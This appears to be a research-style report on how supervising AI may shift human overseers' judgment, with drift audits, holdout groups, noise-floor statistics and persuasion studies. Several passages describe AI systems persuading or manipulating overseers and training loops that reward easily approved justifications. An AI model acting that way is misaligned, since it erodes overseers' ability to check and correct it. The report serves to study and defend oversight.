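# Safeguards against AI changing its own overseers: unexposed reference groups, drift audits, rotation and deliberation rules

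## How supervising AI can change the people who do it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people approve, correct or train AI systems. Some arrangements also use AI models as overseers, but in this report "overseer" means a person unless stated otherwise. Overseers spend much of their day reading AI output, such as answers, code, plans and the justifications for those plans. Exposure is contact with AI output that could change how an overseer judges. Drift is a lasting change, for better or worse, in how an overseer judges the same kind of case.

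Developers rely on overseers during training to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. After release, an overseer often has to approve the system's proposed actions, such as deleting a file or sending money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why testing before release cannot replace that person. Developers build AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, for tasks that nobody has spelled out in advance. They therefore cannot list every possible sequence of actions, and testing long sequences costs far more than testing single answers. The European Union's AI Act also treats human oversight as a main protection and expects overseers to be able to override the system.

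Overseers increasingly judge AI outputs with help from AI. A person who cannot check ten thousand lines of code may ask a model to point out likely errors and then decide. Researchers call it amplified oversight when developers train the next model on such assisted judgments, and they hope it will let people supervise systems that know more than they do. The new model then helps the overseer judge harder outputs, and the cycle repeats. Each round's judgments therefore affect the next round through both the new model's training and the advice it gives. If overseers have begun to accept weak arguments for risky actions, training will favour weak arguments, and the same overseers will then read more of them.

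### Judgment outside its familiar conditions

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, raised the worry that even an AI with no hostile intent could lead people's moral judgment astray. Machine learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen because they produce wrong answers. Dai saw no reason to think human values were more robust. People acquired their moral judgment in a fairly narrow range of situations, and an AI that sincerely served them could quickly move them out of that range by giving them new powers or offering options that some part of their motivation cannot resist. An AI that tries to find out what people like most is also, in effect, searching for inputs that make their preferences go wrong. Asked for help with a moral question, it might produce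 an argument that is wrong but extremely convincing.

Dai suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly almost everywhere around it. If so, faithfully following its overseers is not enough to make an AI safe, because it will also follow them when their judgment has been distorted. Dai also raised the problem of deliberate manipulation, which looks easier to carry out than to defend against. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the desired belief, but nobody has a good test that would let a defender tell manipulation from useful information.

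Other alignment researchers accepted that people have such weaknesses but disputed how much follows from them. They argued that people can also reason slowly and explicitly, which has worked in environments very unlike those humans evolved in, so this reasoning might notice when a quick intuition has failed. Dai granted that quick intuition and slow reasoning check each other, but he thought the check too weak to survive heavy optimisation, since both can err in the same direction and either can overrule the other. His case rests on an analogy, and no experiment has tested it at the scale he had in mind. Researchers have measured only how working or talking with present systems affects people's attention, skill and opinions.

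### Five kinds of change

A hypothetical laboratory helps to distinguish these. It employs 60 working overseers, who approve or refuse an AI system's proposals, such as altering a piece of software or copying a dataset to an outside server. The AI writes a justification for each proposal. The laboratory also keeps an archive of 1,000 old cases, with the verdict an overseer gave at the time. Overseers originally refused 250 of these cases, but the present staff would refuse only 200.

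The 50 missing refusals have several possible causes. The AI may have persuaded overseers to change their beliefs about the world, for instance about how often copied data leaks. Overseers may have lost skill, perhaps because they have not written or debugged code themselves for a year, so that they look as hard as before but can no longer find the flaw. They may have become less vigilant and stopped looking for flaws they could still find. Their standards may have shifted, so that they see the same flaw but no longer think it is serious enough to refuse. Some of the old refusals may also have been mistakes that the staff have learned not to make.

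The laboratory could distinguish some of these changes by telling an overseer that a particular approved proposal contains a flaw and asking where it is. An overseer who had become less vigilant would now probably find the flaw, while one who had lost the skill would not. One whose standards had shifted would point to it and approve the proposal anyway. An overseer whom the AI had persuaded of something false and one who had learned something true would both explain why it is not a flaw, so the test would not distinguish between them.

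Overseers' judgments can change without getting worse. A laboratory that treated every departure from its old verdicts as damage would preserve its errors as well as its sound judgments. Counting altered verdicts shows how much the overseers' judgments have changed, but the laboratory needs other evidence to tell whether they have become more accurate. Comparing overseers with unexposed people does not automatically settle this, because researchers dispute whether unexposed people judge better.

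### Lost skill and lost vigilance

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least ready in the rare emergency that calls for a human. AI agents also generate plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for approval so often that people begin to approve without paying much attention. Reviewers then fall back on shortcuts, such as taking a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

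If developers count tired reviewers' approvals as successes and train on them, the system may come to produce the confident, easily skimmed summaries that those reviewers approve. Such summaries make scrutiny harder still. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can arise whenever the approval developers measure diverges from the careful checking they want.

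They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise a plan that is still unfolding. The difference is real, but it does not show that adaptation will fail. The work is a position paper that draws on studies of automation and of AI users, many of which were short or relied on self-report. It presents the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet observed the loop from end to end.

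Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on vigilance in *Looks Fine to Me*. They interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. After repeated success, people saw less value in further checking. One described examining the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. Some had relaxed on purpose because the stakes were low. Others noticed only afterwards, such as a user who was shocked when an AI cited an article that did not exist and went back to verifying its output.

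The same team then watched 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, which passed the checks and was visible only on closer inspection. In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 per cent). After seeing the results of their first three solutions, they did so in 18 of 35 (51 per cent). Everyone received that feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Participants' confidence gave little warning of missed defects. Where they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five in 79 per cent of cases.

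Seeing a failure helped participants catch later defects, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task lay in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but only six people produced those 11 tasks, so the 9 per cent rate is weak evidence by itself. The experiment took place in one sitting. It shows lapses of attention, which count as drift only if they become habitual, and it cannot show whether months of supervision erode skill. Skill did matter, with the seven advanced programmers resolving 57 per cent of silent defects and the six beginners 17 per cent.

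### How far AI moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten turns with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5.

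A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training and instructions did. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with a shift in opinion about 1.6 points larger. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling the model to rely on facts and evidence increased it by 27 per cent compared with simply telling it to persuade. Factual accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an estimated average shift of 16 points when all such factors were set to maximize persuasion, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

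Effects were smaller in other settings. Vargiu and Nai also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model that favoured one candidate. Support moved by two or three points, still more than political advertising usually achieves. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. An overseer reading a routine justification may not expect persuasion.

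*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, and found that AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader. The paper's four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four measured opinion on the same 0 to 100 scale and used a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

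| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers followed up months later.

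Hackenburg and colleagues favour volume as the explanation for the AI's lead over coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in participants' views well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05.

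Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems among those whom a misaligned system might try to sway, but their participants were survey volunteers discussing public policy. A laboratory's overseers may be harder to persuade, since they know their field and can often look a claim up. In the study, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). But overseers also read AI justifications all day for months, and a single conversation of about 14 minutes is weak evidence of how that affects them. No experiment of this size has used working overseers.

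### When change is improvement

How an AI argues may not be enough to separate learning from harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call persuasion rational when it offers evidence that the listener can weigh, and manipulative when it bypasses the listener's reasoning. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, comparing conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to static cards that were just as one-sided. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for such cues, and 8.8 per cent when they did not. Both versions moved opinion more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other. In the health studies, the version without those instructions strengthened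 people's existing leanings less often than the cards did, so results from politics may not carry over to an overseer's work.

The size of a shift also doesn't show whether it was a good one. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI with no instruction to persuade, which only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. An AI that had to do without facts lowered it by 3.8 points. Most people would call the larger change learning, yet it is about as large as GPT-4o's effect on political opinion, and facts, or claims that pass for facts, seem to cause much of the change in both cases. The laboratory's 50 missing refusals could therefore have come from good explanations or from many unchecked claims, and the overseers themselves may not know which.

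### Four families of safeguard

Laboratories could respond in four ways. Unexposed reference groups are competent people whom the laboratory keeps away from AI output, so that it can compare their verdicts with those of its 60 overseers. In a drift audit, overseers rejudge old cases and the laboratory compares the new verdicts with the stored ones. Rotation limits how long any one person stays exposed. Deliberation protocols are fixed rules on what overseers see, in what order, and how they discuss and decide. For example, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before they read the AI's recommendation. Reference groups and audits both work by counting disagreements, and to interpret the count, the laboratory needs to know how often an overseer who has not changed will give a different verdict on the same case.

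## How much human judgments vary when nothing has changed

An overseer may approve a proposal in March and refuse the same proposal in April without having drifted. People answer the same question differently from one week to the next because they are tired, their mood has changed, or the case was a close call. The noise floor is the disagreement between two sessions that appears when people's underlying views have not changed. Suppose the laboratory finds that its overseers now depart from their old verdicts on 18 per cent of cases. Most of that is noise if the same people would contradict themselves on 15 per cent after a single week, but most of it is change if they would do so on only 2 per cent. Researchers who build simulations of real people face the same problem, and some score a simulation against how consistently the person answers on a retest.

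### The same moral questions, asked again

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, invented situations where someone must decide whether to let one person die to save several. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults whether the sacrifice was appropriate in five of these dilemmas, then asked them again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, which Helzer's team considered highly consistent. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second.

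An average can hide changes, though, because someone who switches from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another can end up with the same average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, counted the changes on each dilemma separately. They put six dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all of them British, twice within six to eight days, and changed the characters' names to make earlier answers harder to remember. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with "neither" in the middle. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint to the opposite side. People who switched sides moved 3.56 points on average, more than half the scale.

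The correlation was again 0.66. Judgments about dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations for other measures of moral judgment and found values from 0.44 to 0.82. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that dilemmas and two moral questionnaires performed similarly on three measures of stability.

If people had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes ought to have lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same participants back a week later, analysed the answers of 241, and found that changes generally did not persist. People who had switched sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching between the second and third as people who had not. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they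 accounted for 19 per cent of the early reversals, only slightly more than their share. People often misreport why they changed their minds, so these self-reports are weaker evidence than the failure of the changes to last.

Researchers who train AI on people's moral choices have since run similar tests on a real hospital decision: which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave participants 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped from left to right and their features reordered. In the larger of the two experiments, the 52 people analysed gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three contested pairs. Only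 five of them never varied.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. More than 1,400 people started the study, and those who stayed for three sessions and passed every attention check may be steadier than the rest.

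### Close calls are the least stable

In both kidney studies, people contradicted themselves most on the pairs they found hardest to decide. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices on all the pairs to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, such as the years of life a transplant would add, then added up the weights to score each patient. People switched more often when the two patients' scores were closer. The amount of information mattered less. The patients in one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features, as did those in all three contested pairs, but nearly every feature in the obvious pair favoured the same patient.

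The dilemmas show a similar contrast. Twenty per cent of participants switched sides on whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, but only 8 per cent did so on whether a surgeon should kill a patient to provide organs for five others. Overseers will probably contradict themselves most on borderline proposals, where a persuasive justification could also most easily change their verdict.

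These participants were members of the public judging imaginary cases. Trained overseers who answer for their decisions may be more consistent, but that can't be assumed, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which professional philosophers were swayed by some of the same irrelevant influences as everyone else. A laboratory would have to measure how much its own staff's judgments vary when nothing has changed, using the kind of cases they handle.

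### The flip model

The published figures measure inconsistency in different ways. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14 per cent is the rate at which answers differed between two sessions. The kidney studies report how often a person departed from their own usual answer, which gives a smaller number for the same amount of noise. A simple model converts one measure into the other.

Suppose an overseer has a settled view on every case, either approve or refuse, and on any given occasion gives the opposite answer with probability e. Two sessions disagree when exactly one of the two answers is a departure. This can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so the rate of disagreement is

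r = 2e(1 − e).

With e = 0.08, r is 14.7 per cent, close to the reversal rate in the dilemmas.

Now suppose that a share d of the overseer's settled views has really changed between the sessions. Where the view is unchanged, the sessions still disagree at rate r. Where it has changed, they disagree unless exactly one answer is a departure, so at rate 1 − r. Overall, the sessions disagree at the rate

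(1 − d)r + d(1 − r) = r + d(1 − 2r).

If 5 per cent of judgments have really changed (d), disagreement rises from 14.7 to 18.2 per cent. The increase is only 3.5 points because random variation sometimes makes a changed judgment match the old one. The laboratory calculates d by subtracting r, the disagreement expected when nothing has changed, from the observed disagreement and dividing the result by 1 − 2r.

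The table applies the model to the kidney results, as if every participant were equally unsteady.

| Cases | Departures from usual answer (e) | Disagreement with no real change (r) | Disagreement if 5% of views changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, obvious pairs | 1% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Keswani and colleagues, steadiest pair | 6% | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| Worked example | 8% | 14.7% | 18.2% |
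| Boerstler and colleagues, contested pairs | 14% | 24.1% | 26.7% |
| Keswani and colleagues, least steady pair | 20% | 32.0% | 33.8% |

Almost every real change in judgment on obvious cases shows up as extra disagreement, but on the cases where judgments are least steady, a five-point change adds less than two points of disagreement. Obvious cases are therefore a more sensitive test, but overseers may be less likely to drift on them.

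Some people's judgments vary more than others'. In Boerstler's contested pairs, some participants never varied and others split their answers evenly, and allowing for these differences lowers the 24 per cent to about 20. The published departure rates are also slightly too low, because they count whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one. By that measure, someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would appear 62 per cent consistent on average.

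### How many verdicts reveal a change

Even a laboratory that knows its floor needs enough verdicts to detect a rise of a few points above it. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate, is √(r(1 − r)/n) for n cases. For one overseer who rejudges 200 cases it is about 2.5 points, so the 3.5 points that real change adds are only 1.4 standard errors. Among 60 overseers whose views had not changed, about five would reach 18.2 per cent by chance, so that rate would not be enough to show that any one overseer had drifted.

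If 60 overseers each rejudge the 200 cases, they produce 12,000 pairs of verdicts. The standard error falls to about 0.3 points, which makes a rise of 3.5 points easy to detect. But this calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, and they aren't when everyone judges the same cases. A proposal that is a close call for one overseer tends to be a close call for others, and a news story about stolen data may change many overseers' views of the same proposal in the same week.

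If changes of verdict on the same case have a correlation of only 0.05 between overseers, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 59 × 0.05, or about 4. The standard error doubles to 0.64 points, and the 12,000 pairs carry as much information as about 3,000 independent ones. A 3.5-point change would still be detectable, but a 1-point change would not. To do much better, the laboratory would need more cases rather than more overseers, because the standard error could not fall below 0.56 points however many people judged those 200 cases. It can also measure the floor with the same people on the same cases, which removes the uncertainty that comes from some cases being harder than others. It must choose the cases without regard to their old verdicts, because rejudging only old refusals, for example, creates false drift.

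Disagreement can also rise because overseers become more careless. If e goes from 8 to 10 per cent, r rises to 18 per cent with no change in anyone's views, which is almost exactly what 5 per cent of real change produces. To tell the two apart, the laboratory could hold two sessions close together now, as well as comparing present verdicts with old ones. Overseers who had become more careless would disagree with themselves at 18 per cent between the two recent sessions. Overseers whose views had changed but who were no more careless than before would disagree with themselves at only 14.7 per cent between those sessions, although they would depart from their old verdicts at 18 per cent.

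### Separating unreliable answers from changed views

Choosing the gap between sessions is difficult. *Two Path Analytic Models Of Test Retest Reliability* notes that a retest after a few days can make answers look more reliable than they are, while one after several months can make them look less reliable. People may remember their earlier answers after a short gap, and their views may really change over a long one. With only two sessions, nobody can tell how much each of these affects the amount of disagreement.

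The sociologist D. R. Heise published a way round this in 1969, using three sessions. Suppose overseers rate how risky a proposal is, instead of only approving or refusing it. Reliability is the correlation that two sessions would show if nobody's underlying view had changed. Stability is the correlation between the underlying views themselves at two dates. The correlation that researchers observe between the first and second sessions, r12, is reliability multiplied by the stability between those dates, and the same holds for the second and third sessions, r23. Between the first and third sessions, views have had both intervals in which to change, so r13 is reliability multiplied by both stabilities. When one multiplies r12 by r23, reliability therefore appears twice, and dividing by r13 leaves it once:

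reliability = r12 × r23 / r13.

If r12 and r23 are both 0.72 and r13 is 0.648, reliability is 0.5184 / 0.648 = 0.80. Stability is r13 / r23 = 0.90 over the first interval and r13 / r12 = 0.90 over the second. Unreliable answers lower the correlation by a fifth, and the underlying views also drift a little in each interval. Someone who looked only at the 0.72 might think the overseers were less reliable than they are. R Documentation's *heise* describes free software that does the calculation.

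The method gives the right answer only if answers are equally reliable in all three sessions, errors in one session are unrelated to those in another, and views at the first session don't help predict views at the third once views at the second are known. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small violations of this last condition can bias the estimate badly, and that the estimate varies widely from sample to sample, especially when views are unstable. Practice can also make reliability unequal across sessions. In the dilemma study, the correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two sessions to 0.74 between the last two. The rise would appear as steadier views in Heise's formula, but participants may simply have become used to the task.

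Correlations also cannot reveal a shift that moves everyone equally. If three overseers rate a proposal's risk at 6, 4 and 2, and a year later at 5, 3 and 1, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is a perfect 1, even though all three now think the proposal is safer. A laboratory that tracked only correlations could report excellent stability while its whole staff became more permissive, so it also has to track the average rating or the share of refusals.

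### Lasting change and temporary fluctuation

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined how often adults change their views for good. They used data from the General Social Survey, which asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years, and compared two accounts of what happens between interviews. If people update their views and the changes last, the second answer best predicts the third, and the first adds no further information. If people have settled dispositions and only fluctuate around them, the first and second answers predict the third equally well.

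For each question, Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ, the share of the prediction that came from the second answer. φ is 0.5 for pure fluctuation and approaches 1 for pure updating. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 questions, and most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

In one of Kiley and Vaisey's examples, 2,259 people said whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If every change were a fluctuation, the unusual answer would be as likely to have come first as second, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given their second answer again at the third interview. Since 147 did, Kiley and Vaisey counted the surplus of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because some of the expected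 129 may also have changed their minds permanently. The total would also be 147 if 37 people, still under 2 per cent of the sample, had really changed their minds and half of the other 220 had repeated their second answer by chance.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of people changed lastingly on most questions, and no more than 5 per cent did on any question. Views on gay rights, which public figures were debating intensely at the time, changed more than most. So did churchgoing and party membership, which other people can see and help to keep in place. Adults may therefore hold most of their views steadily until something in their surroundings puts strong pressure on them, and reading AI justifications all day could do that.

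Like a correlation, the test would miss a shift that affected all overseers alike, because a constant in its equation absorbs such shifts. Errors in recording answers also look like fluctuation and pull φ towards 0.5. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objected that findings of stability rest on short panels and conflict with evidence that views change after major life transitions. Lersch's model, fitted to six long-running panels, allows for change throughout adulthood. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the dispute to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Both sides studied ordinary life, and becoming an overseer may be more like a major life transition than an average two-year period.

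### Error, or no settled view

The flip model treats every departure as a mistake about a view the overseer holds, but on some cases the overseer may hold no view. Kiley and Vaisey discuss an old argument, associated with the political scientist Philip Converse, that people asked about unfamiliar issues make up an answer on the spot. Such an answer can't be a mistake about the overseer's view, because there is no view, and it makes no sense to ask what share of settled views has changed on those cases.

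Some of the kidney results fit indifference between patients better than carelessness. In the larger of Boerstler's experiments, participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time, so slips of the hand explain little of the inconsistency. On contested pairs, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), perhaps because they were hesitating between patients they found equally deserving. Someone who is indifferent can choose differently each day while following the same principles, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, but the choice still matters to the patients.

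Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting itself. Models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly still agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs across sessions. A laboratory that compares models of its overseers, instead of their verdicts, also needs to measure how much disagreement the fitting produces.

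Keswani and colleagues divided their participants by how steady their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 who were steady on both counts relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. The 153 who were unsteady on both counts kept using many features and changed the weight they gave to each. They may not yet have formed a view, or may have preferred to consider every case afresh. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. AI models trained on some of a group's choices mispredicted its other choices 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group than for the steady group.

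A laboratory could test whether overseers lack a settled view by offering them a third verdict, "too close to call", and seeing whether they use it for the cases on which they had contradicted themselves. It could also show an overseer two of their own conflicting verdicts and ask which one they stand by. Someone who had made a mistake should be able to pick one and explain the other, whereas someone without a settled view might defend either.

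An AI's justifications could give overseers a settled view where they had none. Suppose that on contested proposals an overseer departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, and that after months of reading the same kind of argument the rate falls to 5 per cent. Two sessions close together would disagree on 9.5 per cent of these proposals instead of 24. The overseer would look more reliable on a retest, whether or not the arguments were sound. To find out how much the AI contributed to that steadiness, the laboratory would need to know how similar people judge the same proposals without having read its justifications.

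## Comparing working overseers with a group kept unexposed

The simplest way to find out whether an AI is changing its overseers' judgment is to keep some overseers away from its output altogether. The laboratory then compares the judgments of this holdout group with those of the overseers who work with the AI. Drug trials use the same method, comparing patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't.

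### Running a holdout group

Suppose the laboratory has 80 qualified overseers and draws lots to assign 60 to work with the AI and 20 to the holdout group. If people chose their own group, those who already trusted AI might volunteer to work with it, and the laboratory would mistake their trust for an effect of the work. With a lottery, the groups differ at the start only by chance.

Before anyone begins, all 80 judge the same set of proposals without any AI justifications. This baseline shows how much the two groups differ by chance after the lottery. In the example below, the proposals are borderline, and the overseers refuse most of them at first.

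For the next six months, the 60 working overseers read the AI's proposals and justifications every day. The 20 holdouts review comparable proposals written by people, because they would be a poor comparison if they got out of practice. The laboratory also has to stop AI output from reaching the holdouts by other routes.

Then all 80 judge proposals a second time, again without AI justifications. The laboratory can reuse the first set, but overseers may remember their old verdicts. It can instead choose new proposals, which may be easier or harder to judge. Everyone judges the same new proposals, so a change in difficulty should affect both groups about equally.

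### Difference in differences

The laboratory calculates how much each group's approval rate changed and subtracts one change from the other. If W stands for the working overseers' rate, H for the holdouts' rate, and 1 and 2 for the two sessions, then

effect of exposure = (W2 − W1) − (H2 − H1).

Suppose the working overseers approved 25 per cent of proposals in the baseline session and 37 per cent six months later, while the holdouts went from 25 to 29 per cent. The working overseers' approval rate rose by 12 points and the holdouts' by 4, so the estimated effect of exposure is 8 points. Without a holdout group, the laboratory would have attributed all 12 points to the AI.

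The holdouts' 4-point rise may come from an easier second set of cases, or from everyone relaxing after six months without data leaks. The laboratory doesn't need to know which, as long as it can assume that the working overseers would also have risen by 4 points if they had never seen the AI's output. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and random assignment is the main reason to believe it.

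The assumption is less reliable when the groups start far apart. If the working overseers had approved only 15 per cent at baseline, an influence that moved the holdouts from 25 to 29 per cent might not have moved the working overseers by the same 4 points. If it multiplied everyone's odds of approving by the same factor, it would have raised the working overseers' rate by only 2.8 points, and the formula would understate the effect of exposure by 1.2 points. The laboratory can see such a gap in the baseline session and can reduce the risk by pairing overseers with similar baseline rates before it draws lots.

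### What a larger holdout buys

Overseers don't all change by the same amount, so chance affects the estimate. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is

12 × √(1/60 + 1/20) ≈ 3.1 points.

The estimate of 8 points is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. This would be good evidence that exposure has some effect, but the laboratory couldn't tell whether the effect is trivial or alarming.

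Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The table fixes the number of working overseers at 60 and varies the number of holdouts. Its last column gives the smallest real effect the study would detect four times in five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Holdouts | Standard error (points) | Effect detected four times in five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
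| 40 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 120 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 4.3 |

With 20 holdouts, the laboratory would detect a real effect of 8 points about 73 per cent of the time, but one of 4 points only about 25 per cent of the time. Increasing the holdouts from 20 to 40 helps considerably, but beyond 60 each extra one adds little, because by then the 60 working overseers contribute most of the uncertainty. If the laboratory cannot hire anyone, it could split its 80 people evenly between the two groups. This would lower the standard error to 2.7 points, but a third of the working overseers would have to stop supervising the AI.

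Longer sessions may be a cheaper way to gain precision than a larger holdout group. Part of the 12-point spread comes from people contradicting themselves. Under the flip model, if overseers give the opposite of their settled answer 8 per cent of the time and each session has 25 cases, that noise alone gives individual changes a standard deviation of 7.7 points. With 100 cases per session, it gives 3.8 points and the overall spread falls from 12 points to 10. The standard error with 20 holdouts then falls to 2.6 points, nearly as low as doubling the holdout group would make it.

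These figures also assume that each overseer changes independently of the others, but the 60 working overseers read the same AI's arguments and probably discuss them with each other. A correlation of 0.05 between their changes would raise the standard error from 3.1 to 4.1 points, and an estimate of 8 would then narrowly miss statistical significance. Hiring more holdouts would do little to reduce this added error, so the laboratory would do better to use several separate teams of working overseers.

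### Identical conditions after different exposure

The final session is needed because comparing the two groups' approval rates in their daily work cannot show how much the working overseers have drifted. A justification can persuade an overseer to approve the proposal it accompanies without changing how that overseer judges anything else. If the working overseers approved 50 per cent of proposals with justifications in view and the holdouts approved 29 per cent without them, nobody could tell how much of the 21-point gap was drift.

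Google ran into the same difficulty with the advertisements on its search pages. It tests changes with A/B tests, in which one random group of users gets the existing version of a service (A) and another gets a changed version (B). If B shows more advertisements, people may immediately click more because there is more to click on, but over several months they may learn to ignore advertisements that have disappointed them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that these learned changes are often much smaller than the immediate effect, which shifts with the season and with system updates. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

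When a test ends, Google's researchers give both groups the same version for a while, which they call the post-period. Because both groups are now treated the same, any difference in their behaviour must come from what the users experienced earlier. The researchers also treat both groups the same before the test, to check that the random assignment worked. Using such studies, Google found strong learned effects on smartphones and cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years.

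The last session of a holdout study is a post-period for overseers. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) presents this method as suitable for uses other than advertising. The laboratory must give both groups the same cases, instructions and time limit, and must withhold the justifications from both. It should also let the working overseers practise on a few cases first. They are used to seeing a justification on the screen, so some of their early verdicts might reflect the unfamiliar screen more than any lasting change.

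A post-period gives no result until the exposure ends, which could take months in Google's studies. To follow learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues also showed version B to a second group, redrawn at random every day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw version A. On any day, they could compare people who had seen B for weeks with people who had hardly seen it before, under identical conditions.

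A laboratory could copy Google's method by asking two holdouts each week to spend a day judging proposals with the AI's justifications in view. If the long-exposed overseers approved more of the same proposals than the holdouts did, exposure would have made them easier to persuade. If they approved fewer, they might have learned to see through weak arguments. A session without justifications can't reveal either change. But Google had so many users that almost none of them saw version B twice. With only 20 holdouts, each would see the AI's justifications every ten weeks and would gradually stop being unexposed.

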